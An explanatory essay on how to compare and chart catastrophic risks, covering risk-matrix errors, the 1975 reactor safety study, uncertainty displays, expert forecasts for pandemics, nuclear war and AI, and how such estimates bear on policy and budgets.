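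Errors are most common when more severe events are less likely, as is true of most global catastrophes. Cox found that a risk matrix can then do worse than random choice. For example, a two-by-two grid might have likelihood and severity scales from 0 to 1, each split at 0.5, with the two values for each threat adding up to 0.75. A threat with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both axes and gets the bottom rating, although its expected damage is 0.14. A threat with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 gets a higher rating, although its expected damage is only 0.09. The matrix also puts every other pair with different ratings in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

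According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), the trouble arises because people who design a matrix usually don't know how likelihood and severity are related among the risks they will have to rank. They therefore can't tell in advance how often the matrix will mislead them.

The way a risk matrix assigns points can also reverse the ranking of two threats, even when neither threat has changed. The Society of Petroleum Engineers summarised a review of 30 papers that recommended and used risk matrices. Some users give the worst category the highest number, and others give it the lowest. On a three-by-three grid, one threat might be in the top likelihood band and the bottom severity band, and another in the middle band for both. If 3 is worst, multiplying likelihood by severity gives the first threat 3 points and the second 4, so the second ranks higher. If 1 is worst, the scores are the same,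 but a lower score now means more danger, so the first ranks higher.

Cox also noted that people can't sort uncertain consequences into categories objectively, so two users may give the same risk opposite ratings. For example, someone who expects nuclear war to cause a severe nuclear winter would put it in a higher row than someone who doesn't.

### What grids are still good for

Defenders of risk matrices usually don't claim that they rank risks precisely. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends using a matrix to screen problems and decide which need treatment first and which can wait. Talbot, a risk consultant, points out that Cox called for caution and careful explanation, not for abandoning matrices. Talbot also considers the table of consequences in Cox's paper a poor example, and thinks better definitions would remove some of the ambiguity.

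Clear definitions would help two users agree on a category, but they wouldn't correct the ranking of threats A and B, because the numbers for those threats were already exact. Screening with the grid is safe only if severe but unlikely threats get closer study. A rule that set aside everything scoring 4 or less would have dropped Threat A, which could kill everyone.

Another defence is that no single number measures everything people care about. *Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) compares ten hazards facing the United States, including earthquakes, pandemic influenza, oil spills and a terrorist nuclear bomb. It describes each by 17 attributes, such as average deaths per year, economic damage and how far people can control their exposure. Ranking by deaths alone would make cyberattacks look harmless, and leaving out environmental damage would do the same for oil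 spills.

Lundberg and Willis rounded their figures to one significant digit and gave a low and a high bound for each. For some hazards the bounds were two or three orders of magnitude apart, with the widest ranges for terrorism. They concluded that the estimates were too imprecise to tell many of the risks apart by numbers alone, but could still inform a group that discussed the hazards and ranked them by judgement. A grid with broad categories suits such estimates better than a ranked list of precise figures.

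Chart-makers who have numbers can plot each threat as a point instead of placing it in a cell. If both axes are logarithmic, threats with equal expected deaths lie on the same straight diagonal line, and Threat A would be visibly beyond Threat B's diagonal. Chart-makers can also draw lines through each point along both axes to show how uncertain its position is.

The UK government draws lines to show the uncertainty in a risk's likelihood and impact, but only on the separate charts for individual risks. Officials base the lines on how reliable the evidence is, which assumptions they made and what outside events might change, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). In the 2026 register, one digital-outage risk ranges from a 1% likelihood to more than 25%, and from moderate to catastrophic impact, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk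 Register with Cyber Warnings* reports. That range covers three of the five bands on each axis, or nine of the grid's 25 cells. The main grid, which readers are most likely to see, shows the same risk as a number in one cell.

### The reactor safety study of 1975

In the 1970s, the US government learned how badly a comparison of risks can go when the uncertainty is in the small print. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, hired Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the danger from reactor accidents. About 60 people worked on the study for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They used fault trees and similar diagrams to calculate how chains of equipment failures and human mistakes could melt a reactor's core. People often call the report WASH-1400, after its number.

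The comparison with other dangers began partly as public relations. A 1957 study had estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, and an unpublished update had put the worst case at about 45,000 deaths. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how James Ramey, one of the agency's commissioners, had a section added that compared reactor risks with those of cars, aircraft and other accepted dangers, and how that section became the executive summary.

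The summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used three graphs of exceedance curves, drawn on logarithmic axes, to compare the risks from 100 nuclear power plants with those from human-caused accidents, such as fires and plane crashes, and natural disasters, such as earthquakes and meteors. It concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to cause large numbers of deaths. A table put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

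The notes contained two important qualifications. The nuclear curves counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later deaths from cancer. Rasmussen's team explained that there were no comparable figures for the long-term effects of other accidents. Also, the nuclear probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, and the death tolls by a factor of four.

Those ranges were remarkably narrow. In the same notes, the team said the probability of the largest recorded natural and human-caused disasters could be as low as one-twentieth of the value on the graphs or as high as five times that value. The team was claiming to know the chance of reactor accidents at least as precisely as the chance of the worst disasters on record, even though no accident at an American commercial plant had yet released much radioactivity.

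After criticism from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation in 1975, asked seven outside experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error ranges were "greatly understated". The study's team had too little data, used some doubtful statistics and could not quantify failures in which one event, such as a fire or earthquake, disables several safety systems at once.

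American commercial reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a meltdown, but that record could rule out only meltdown rates dozens of times as high as the study's estimate. The estimated number of early deaths also depended on assumptions about medical care. Lewis and colleagues calculated that about three times as many victims would die with minimal treatment as with the careful hospital care that Rasmussen's team expected.

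The reviewers especially criticized the executive summary, which policymakers and the public had read far more widely than the rest of the report. They thought it had a "soothing tone", gave too little attention to uncertainty and did not show the full consequences of an accident. They also objected to comparing only prompt deaths, because a reactor accident could do much of its harm over decades, while a drowning or a plane crash kills at once.

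The size of the error remained disputed. The electric power industry's research institute replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's results could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four, but were probably too pessimistic. Either error would be small compared with the claimed 10,000-fold gap. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, repeated that the group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk itself. The curve for reactors may have been roughly right, but readers had no way to see how far off it might be.

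In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable. Its chairman sent Congress the new policy in letters (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could no longer use the study's curves or tables to compare nuclear power with other dangers unless they also indicated the wide uncertainty. Anyone who requested the study would also receive the review.

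The commission still supported wider use of probabilities to decide which safety problems mattered most, as the reviewers had recommended. About ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Wellock reports that the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident. Rasmussen's team had expected the main danger to come from huge, sudden failures, but found that small leaks and human error contributed more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says this kind of risk assessment now plays a major role in how it regulates reactors.

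The study's comparison of one reactor failure with another was more useful than its comparison of reactors with hurricanes, because estimates for two failures in the same kind of plant rely on similar data and share many of the same errors. The long record of hurricanes doesn't help readers judge a calculated chance of a meltdown.

### Error bars, dots and moving pictures

Drawing the uncertainty on the chart is better than hiding it in a note, but readers often misunderstand the usual symbols, and even scientists struggle with error bars. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked researchers who had published in journals to move two averages, each with an error bar, until the difference between them was just statistically significant. Many of the 473 respondents had serious misconceptions about what the bars meant.

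The kind of interval matters as well as its shape. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) showed some people intervals for how precisely researchers had measured an average, and others intervals for how widely individual outcomes varied. People who saw the first kind, which is narrower, overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it. A risk chart with a narrow interval around a panel's median could similarly mislead readers into thinking the panel agrees.

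A chart can also replace the bar with dots that readers can count. In a quantile dotplot, each dot stands for an equal share of the possible outcomes, so each of 50 dots represents a 2% chance. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or Cumulative Distribution Functions Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Participants used different displays to decide when to leave for a bus, and earned more for better decisions. Those with 50-dot plots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than people shown no uncertainty. Their decisions were also more consistent.

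Animation can also show uncertainty. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) showed people a rapid series of frames, each with one possible outcome picked at random. Viewers could estimate how likely one quantity was to exceed another by watching how often it did, and they did so much more accurately than people who saw error bars or violin plots (shapes that are widest where values are most common). For most questions about a single quantity, the three displays worked about equally well.

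Later work suggests that no display is best for every task. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2021) compared intervals, curves, dotplots and animations in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*. The displays that led to the least biased estimates did not lead to the best decisions. Adding a mark for the average made people pay slightly less attention to uncertainty. Risk charts could have the same effect, because the central estimate is usually their largest and darkest mark.

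These methods would need changes to show the chance of extinction. A 50-dot plot can't show anything rarer than 1 in 50. Ord's estimate for nuclear war would be one dot in 1,000, and his estimate for asteroids would be one dot in a million. An animation at two frames a second would show the nuclear catastrophe about once every eight minutes and the asteroid about once every six days.

Dot plots and animated charts could both show how much forecasters disagree. A chart-maker could draw 20 dots on a logarithmic axis, each standing for 5% of a panel's answers. Readers would see whether a median of 1% came from people who all said about 1% or from people whose answers ranged from one in a million to 50%. An animated chart could show one forecaster's complete set of estimates in each frame, so readers could see whether people who worry about AI also worry about pandemics, which separate error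 bars can't show.

### The hurricane cone

Millions of people use the hurricane forecast cone to make urgent decisions, so it is a good test of how people read uncertainty. The US National Hurricane Center draws the cone as a white area that widens along a storm's expected path. *Workshop on Quantification, Communication, and Interpretation of Uncertainty* (Whitaker, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) explains how forecasters compare the results of several computer models and consider how far past forecasts missed. The cone shows where the centre of the storm is likely to go and is wide enough to contain it about two-thirds of the time, so the centre moves outside the cone about one time in three.

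*Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes how people misread the forecast cone during the 2004 hurricane season. Before Hurricane Charley, many residents focused on the line down the middle of the cone, which pointed towards Tampa. The storm came ashore further south, still inside the cone, and surprised people who had thought they were safe.

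Some people mistake a wider hurricane forecast cone for a bigger storm. Ruginski, Boone and colleagues (2016), in *Non-expert Interpretations of Hurricane Forecast Uncertainty Visualizations*, showed each participant one of five displays: three versions of the cone, a single track with no uncertainty, or a set of many possible tracks. They asked how much damage the storm would do at different places. People who saw a cone were more likely to believe that the hurricane would grow, although the cone widens only because the forecast becomes less certain.

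Showing many separate tracks reduces that mistake but encourages another. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found in *Effects of Ensemble and Summary Displays on Interpretations of Geospatial Uncertainty Data* that people expected more damage at a location if one of the tracks crossed it. The tracks are only a sample of possible paths, so a place between two of them may be in just as much danger.

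Readers can misread a timeline of existential risk in the same ways they misread storm forecasts. If a chart shows a median curve inside a shaded band that widens towards 2100, some readers will probably follow the line and ignore the band, while others may think the widening band means growing danger. If it shows one curve per forecaster, readers may give too much weight to whichever curve passes through a date they care about. These habits may not carry over exactly from storm forecasts, but they are reason enough to test a chart on readers before publishing it.

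### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Chart-makers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop believing them. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether this happens in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read about subjects such as migration and global warming. Some saw a single figure, others saw it with a numerical range, and others read in words that it was uncertain.

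People in these experiments noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly. Most of the decline came from verbal statements of uncertainty rather than numerical ranges. A chart-maker who writes "1%, with a range from 0.1% to 5%" should lose less trust than one who calls the figure "highly uncertain". But the ranges tested were mostly far narrower than those for existential risk, where the high estimate can be thousands of times the low one. Readers might reasonably take such a wide range as a sign that nobody knows the answer.

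Trust isn't always a sign that a chart has worked. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations* (2022), Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues showed 1,299 people graphs of forecast Covid deaths. Trust rose with the number of forecasts on a graph, then levelled off at about six to nine. Yet people trusted some of the simplest graphs most, including one with a single forecast and one with a 95% interval. They trusted intervals labelled 50% or 25% almost as much as the 95% interval, although the true value should fall outside them far more often. People were most likely to predict a trend that didn't match what happened when they saw the graph with the 95% interval.

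A chart can also let readers see how estimates disagree. Lorch's interactive chart of existential risks lets readers switch between Ord's estimates and an earlier set by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. Its explanation opens with a warning that the forecasts are highly uncertain. The chart also shows how much various precautions might reduce each risk. Lorch discloses that the experts behind those figures had less than ten minutes each to produce them, a kind of detail that few static charts give.

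Few if any of the published experiments have tested how people read probabilities as low as those for extinction. They used bus arrivals, storm tracks and unemployment figures, which readers have some experience with, and most of the chances involved are well above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment on question formats did involve tiny probabilities, but it tested how people estimate them, not how they read them on a chart. A useful next experiment would show people the same extinction forecasts on linear and logarithmic axes, with and without the spread of answers, and ask which threat is larger, by how much, and how sure the forecasters were.

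## Comparing pandemics, nuclear war and AI

Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics about 33 times as high as the risk from nuclear war. The XPT superforecasters reversed the order, rating extinction from nuclear weapons 7.4 times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. The two ratios differ about 250-fold, and other estimates fall in between.

| Source | Outcome | Pandemics | Nuclear war | AI |
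|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 3.3% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction before 2100 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| XPT domain experts | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.55% | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| XPT superforecasters | 10% of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | 1.8% | 4% | 2.1% |

The pandemic column covers only engineered pathogens, except in the last row, which adds the medians for engineered pathogens (0.8%) and natural ones (1%).

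AI has the highest figure in all four rows about extinction or existential catastrophe. The order of pandemics and nuclear war depends on who answered. When the outcome is the death of a tenth of humanity, nuclear war has the highest figure, and natural disease makes up more than half of the pandemic figure.

The row for domain experts is weaker evidence for a ranking than it looks, because different people supplied each column. Seven biorisk experts gave the pandemic figure, and 29 AI experts took part. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, recalls that there were only about ten nuclear experts. People may choose to study a threat because it worries them, and if that raises AI experts' answers more than nuclear experts', it could change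 the ranking.

Samotsvety ranks the risks differently for a million deaths in a single year within the next ten years: war 23% (with answers from 18% to 40%), natural pandemics 22% (10% to 30%) and AI 10% (1% to 40%). The group's notes on war give 25% instead of 23%, and list five answers. Adding a sixth answer of 18%, the bottom of the range in the table, lowers the average to 23%, so one forecaster probably accounts for the difference. That person's answer would have cut war's lead over natural pandemics from three points to one.

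### Why the pandemic estimates differ so much

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war, at 0.1% and 0.074%. Almost all of the 250-fold difference comes from engineered pandemics, where Ord's figure is about 330 times theirs. Part of that gap may arise because Ord includes pandemics that cause a permanent collapse without killing everyone, while the superforecasters estimated only extinction. The way the tournament collected its figure also affects the gap.

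Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that participants answered the questions about pandemic extinction outside the main tournament, in one survey before it and another after it, and gave no reasons for their answers. Unlike the nuclear and AI figures, the pathogen figures did not come out of months of debate, though participants had debated related questions between the surveys, such as the chance that a pathogen would kill 1% of humanity.

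The superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold between the two surveys, to 0.01%. The first figure would therefore have been about 0.1%, slightly above their figure for nuclear weapons, so the reversal of Ord's ranking may depend on which survey a chart-maker uses. Some of the change may have come from people dropping out. All 89 superforecasters completed the first survey but only 73 completed the second, and the number of biorisk experts fell from 14 to seven.

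The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no state or other group would kill 100,000 people with a biological weapon by 2050, yet they gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of ending humanity by 2100. The superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks by 2050 but gave extinction a hundredth of the experts' probability. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways a disaster could happen, or that the experts were thinking of other ways, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

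Williams also reports that every group in the tournament considered biological threats the least likely of the three to cause extinction. But the experts' median estimate was higher for engineered pathogens (1%) than for nuclear weapons (0.55%). A ranking based on seven people's answers can easily change with how the participants are grouped.

### What is unknown about each threat

Forecasters have a long record of natural pandemics but agree little on how it applies to rare, extreme outbreaks today. XPT teams most often put the historical rate of a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a probability of roughly 20% to 24% by 2100. The median expert gave a lower figure, 8.1%, and the median superforecaster gave 3.6%, mostly because medicine has improved. The superforecasters' figure is about a sixth of what the historical rate implies,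 a gap only slightly larger than the fivefold range in the teams' usual estimates of that rate, 0.1% to 0.5% a year. One team added that many of the worst epidemics began when an existing disease reached people with no immunity to it, as smallpox did in the Americas. In a connected world, that would now usually take a new disease.

Engineered pandemics have no comparable record. Forecasters disagreed about whether to count only confirmed attacks, such as Japan's use of biological weapons in China, or to include attempted and suspected ones. Many doubted that an army would want a weapon it couldn't aim. Others replied that a group without nuclear weapons might want a biological weapon as a deterrent, and that technology could make these weapons cheaper and easier to target.

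For nuclear war, the main unknowns are whether a conflict would escalate and how severe a nuclear winter would be. Nuclear weapons have been used in one war, and there have been several close calls. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) cites James Acton, who wrote about nuclear risk for Metaculus and thinks that forecasting nuclear use from this record is about as hard as forecasting the 2024 US presidential election from the results of the elections before 1804. Better climate models could narrow the range of possible death tolls but wouldn't show whether a leader would order a second strike.

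AI has no record of catastrophe at all, so an estimate depends almost entirely on assumptions about future systems. One Samotsvety forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. The forecaster then put the chance of a million deaths in a year at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%.

Another said their answer moved between 0.2% and 20%. That is a hundredfold range for one person, over only ten years.

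### Testing a ranking

How far we can trust a ranking of two threats depends on the gap between their estimated risks and the uncertainty in each estimate. Suppose the base-ten logarithm of each threat's risk follows a normal distribution, with mean μA and standard deviation σA for threat A, and μB and σB for threat B. A standard deviation of 1 means there is about a two-thirds chance that the risk is within a factor of ten of the central estimate.

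If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference between the logarithms also follows a bell curve. Its centre is μA − μB. Its standard deviation is √(σA² + σB²), because the squares of independent standard deviations add up. The chance that A's risk is higher than B's is therefore

P(A above B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a tenfold gap with one order of magnitude of doubt on each side, z is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the chance is about 76%. Since these risks are degrees of belief, "higher" here means higher in the judgement of someone with much better evidence.

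| Gap between the estimates | Half an order of magnitude of doubt on each | One order | Two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 75% | 63% | 57% |
| 10 times | 92% | 76% | 64% |
| 100 times | 99.8% | 92% | 76% |
| 100,000 times | Over 99.99% | 99.98% | 96% |

If each estimate is uncertain by one order of magnitude, Ord's ranking of AI above engineered pandemics, based on a threefold difference in risk, has a 63% chance of being right. His ranking of AI above nuclear war has a 92% chance, and his ranking of AI above asteroids has a 99.98% chance. The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above engineered pathogens, which has a 73% chance of being right under the same assumption. Ord ranked those two risks in the opposite order, with an 86% chance of being right. The two rankings can't both be right, so at least one set of estimates must be more uncertain or more biased than the test assumes.

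The XPT answers give a rough idea of how large the uncertainty should be. The median estimate of yearly extinction risk was ten times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons. If a bell curve described the spread of answers, its standard deviation would be about 1.7 orders of magnitude for AI and 1.1 for nuclear weapons. The formula then gives a roughly 69% chance that one randomly chosen participant's estimate for AI would be higher than another's for nuclear weapons. The spread measures disagreement between people, not any one person's uncertainty, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming an uncertainty much smaller than an order of magnitude.

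The formula is wrong when the estimates share errors. Some shared errors make a ranking safer. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others. If someone who is too gloomy overstates both risks tenfold, their order doesn't change. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the bottom of the fraction becomes

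√(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB).

If two risk estimates differ tenfold and each has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the chance that the risks are ranked correctly from 76% to 84%.

A bias that affects only one threat can change the ranking. If a survey attracts people who are unusually worried about AI, and their answers for AI are ten times too high, correcting them would erase a tenfold lead over nuclear war, and the survey would no longer show which risk is greater. Recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't help. Counting how many charts put AI first wouldn't help either if their makers had read the same books and each other's estimates.

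The bell curve fits the AI answers poorly. In the XPT, the 5th-percentile answer for AI was about 10,000 times lower than the median, while the 95th-percentile answer was only about 46 times higher. The answers for nuclear weapons were less lopsided, so the ranking reverses among the most optimistic answers. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 5th percentile for nuclear weapons was 7.4 times the 5th percentile for AI. For probabilities above about 10%, log-odds work better than logarithms, because a curve fitted to log-odds can't extend past 100%.

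Threats can also be connected in ways that fix which is more likely. Samotsvety gives war 23% and a third world war 12%. With an order of magnitude of uncertainty on each, the formula gives only a 58% chance that war is more likely, but war can't be less likely, because every world war is a war. The forecaster who allowed for superintelligence in the war row put the risk of a deadly war at 60% if superintelligence arrives and about 25% if it doesn't. Anyone who shares that view and learns that AI is advancing faster than expected should raise their estimates for AI, war and any other threat that AI makes worse.

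### What the US government asked for

The US government has also compared these threats, mostly without ranking them by probability. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 with bipartisan support. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. They must also add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal emergency plans and test it in an exercise. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the Act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Ord's definition also covers permanent collapse and dystopia.

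The RAND assessment published in late October 2024 was the first response to the law. RAND's own page for the report by Willis and colleagues promises estimates of likelihood and consequences "where feasible". These are the likelihoods in the report's summary of its findings:

| Hazard | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One eruption of the largest grade about every 15,000 years |
| Asteroids and comets | About 30 metres across: every 100 years; 300 metres: every 100,000 years; 3 kilometres: every 10 million years |
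| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% |
| Pandemics | No probability |
| AI | No probability; "deeply uncertain" |

Even the rows with numbers can't be ranked, because they don't give the chance of the same amount of harm. One gives the frequency of eruptions, another the chance of a temperature rise, and another the range of other people's estimates of the risk of war.

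Willis and colleagues didn't try to make the rows comparable because there is too little evidence about several of the threats. They doubted that even a careful procedure for questioning experts would produce reliable probabilities for very new or poorly understood threats. They also thought that ranking such different processes by probability would hide more information than it revealed. For AI, they found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling, and noted that the risk depends on what people decide to do about safety.

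They instead described how each disaster could unfold, what it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. Their main chart plots hazards by the quality of the evidence and the geographic reach of the harm. It shows where research is most needed, but it has no axis for likelihood, so readers can't use it to tell which disaster to expect.

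The team still compared risks over time and concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising overall and would probably keep rising over the next decade, while the risk from volcanoes and asteroids would stay level or fall. It couldn't say with confidence how much the risk from AI would change. A claim about the total requires some view of how much each risk matters, even if the weights aren't stated.

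### Should policymakers use these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further than RAND, arguing that governments shouldn't base policy on any of the published estimates of extinction risk from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as research, or to companies using them. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10%, for example, isn't such a reason. Their main example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would place large burdens on some people to prevent a speculative harm.

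They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. Another is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers can for asteroids, but no such theory covers technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on judgement, backed by the forecaster's record. In the XPT, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave answers at least a hundred times lower.

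Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't settle who is right, because it is almost no evidence of skill at estimating tiny probabilities. Suppose two forecasters always know the true chance of an event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their answers differ on only one question in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing with 95% confidence that the unrestricted forecaster is better would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

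Those numbers depend heavily on having the two forecasters answer different questions of every kind. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, and their logarithmic scores were compared question by question, about a thousand questions would be enough. That is feasible for rare events in general, such as bank failures or factory explosions, but the results wouldn't show that skill at forecasting factory explosions carries over to AI. The available scores don't help much either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-run accuracy in the XPT and views on long-run risk.

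Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it are more likely to start forecasting it. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to answer near the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and set them aside because they think people who want restrictions have to justify them. But a decision not to restrict AI also depends on a belief about the danger, and other people suffer the consequences if that belief is wrong.

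Karger defends using numbers on different grounds. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris, published soon after the essay but not as a direct reply to it, Karger points out that people at hearings and workshops on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large. A published set of probabilities gives people something to disagree with. They can say that they are much less worried than the experts, or explain what the experts missed, which makes it easier to find out where the disagreement lies.

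Karger compares this with surveys of expected inflation, which American economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is only partly apt, because economists can check inflation forecasts against monthly figures, while nobody will ever be able to score a forecast of extinction. But economists also use the surveys to track how opinion changes, and surveys of AI risk can do the same, since that doesn't require a known outcome.

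Karger concedes to critics that researchers don't yet know how to elicit very small probabilities, so the figures could be too high or too low, and that officials have good reason to distrust a number from strangers who haven't explained it. American intelligence agencies tried crowd forecasts and mostly left them out of their reports, partly because decision-makers wanted the reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor, who thank Karger for comments on a draft of their essay, likewise ask forecasters to show their evidence and methods, and they praise the XPT for doing so. Karger wants numbers so that people can see where they disagree, while Narayanan and Kapoor object to using those numbers to justify a policy. A reader can accept both positions.

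Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the essay that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future, such as calling a risk "negligible", and that readers take such words to mean very different things. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. That person also gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated total. The mistake rather supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

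Hickman also defends forecasts that keep changing. In December 2021, commentators were still writing that Russia would probably not invade Ukraine. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. This shows that a group can usefully combine scattered evidence about a war. It supports forecasts of AI extinction less strongly, because wars have many precedents and this one began within months of these forecasts.

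Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also work if the risk is high. That test is harder to meet, and applying it requires at least a rough number for "high". How reliable the number must be depends on its use. A government that funds research on AI safety risks wasting some money, while one that halts AI development also gives up the technology's benefits.

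### Dividing a budget

A simple way to turn a risk chart into a budget is to spend on each threat in proportion to its probability. Applied to $100 million and three threats, the rule gives these results:

| Estimates used | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | $74 million | $25 million | $0.7 million |
| XPT domain experts, extinction | $66 million | $22 million | $12 million |
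| XPT superforecasters, extinction | $82 million | $2 million | $16 million |
| XPT superforecasters, 10% of humanity dead | $27 million | $23 million | $50 million |

The budget for nuclear war differs about 70-fold between the first and last rows. Both superforecaster rows come from the same group, so changing only the outcome, from extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity, triples the money for nuclear war and cuts the money for AI by two-thirds.

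Even with exact probabilities, the rule doesn't account for how easily each risk can be reduced. Suppose $100 million would remove a hundredth of a 1% risk, or half of a 0.1% risk. Spending it on the larger risk lowers the total risk by 0.01 percentage points, while spending it on the smaller one lowers the total by 0.05, five times as much.

Spending in proportion to risk is exactly right if each doubling of the money spent on a threat removes the same share of its original risk, and that share is the same for every threat. The benefit of one more dollar is then proportional to r/x, where r is the original risk and x is the money already spent. A budget does the most good when the last dollar spent on each threat achieves the same benefit, so r/x must be equal for all threats, which makes x proportional to r. If money reduces some risks more effectively than others, each r has to be multiplied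 by a measure of that effectiveness, which a risk chart doesn't show.

Willis and colleagues list ways to prevent each disaster, interrupt it, soften its effects and recover from it, which gives a rough idea of how much the responses differ. Governments can act at all four stages of a pandemic, from making laboratories safer to developing vaccines faster. For nuclear war, the options run from arms reduction to shelters and food stores. Nobody has a credible way to prevent a supereruption. For AI, the team lists safer systems, human oversight, the ability to undo a deployment and a pause in development, but marks recovery "not applicable" because the routes to disaster are too uncertain.

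Uncertainty can also change which risk deserves more money. Suppose threat A has a median risk of 0.1% with an uncertainty of half an order of magnitude, and threat B has a median of 0.03% with an uncertainty of a full order. By the ranking formula, A is the larger risk with 68% probability. Yet if both follow log-normal curves, B's mean is 0.43% and A's is only 0.19%, because B might be very high. Someone who wants to prevent the most expected harm should start from the means and give B more attention.

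Hickman makes a similar point about asteroids and AI, arguing that a solid case for a very unlikely disaster should influence a budget less than a rich set of speculative cases for a much larger one. This is reasonable as long as speculation doesn't justify unlimited spending. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, any probability above zero would justify making its prevention the top priority.

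### Preparing for all three at once

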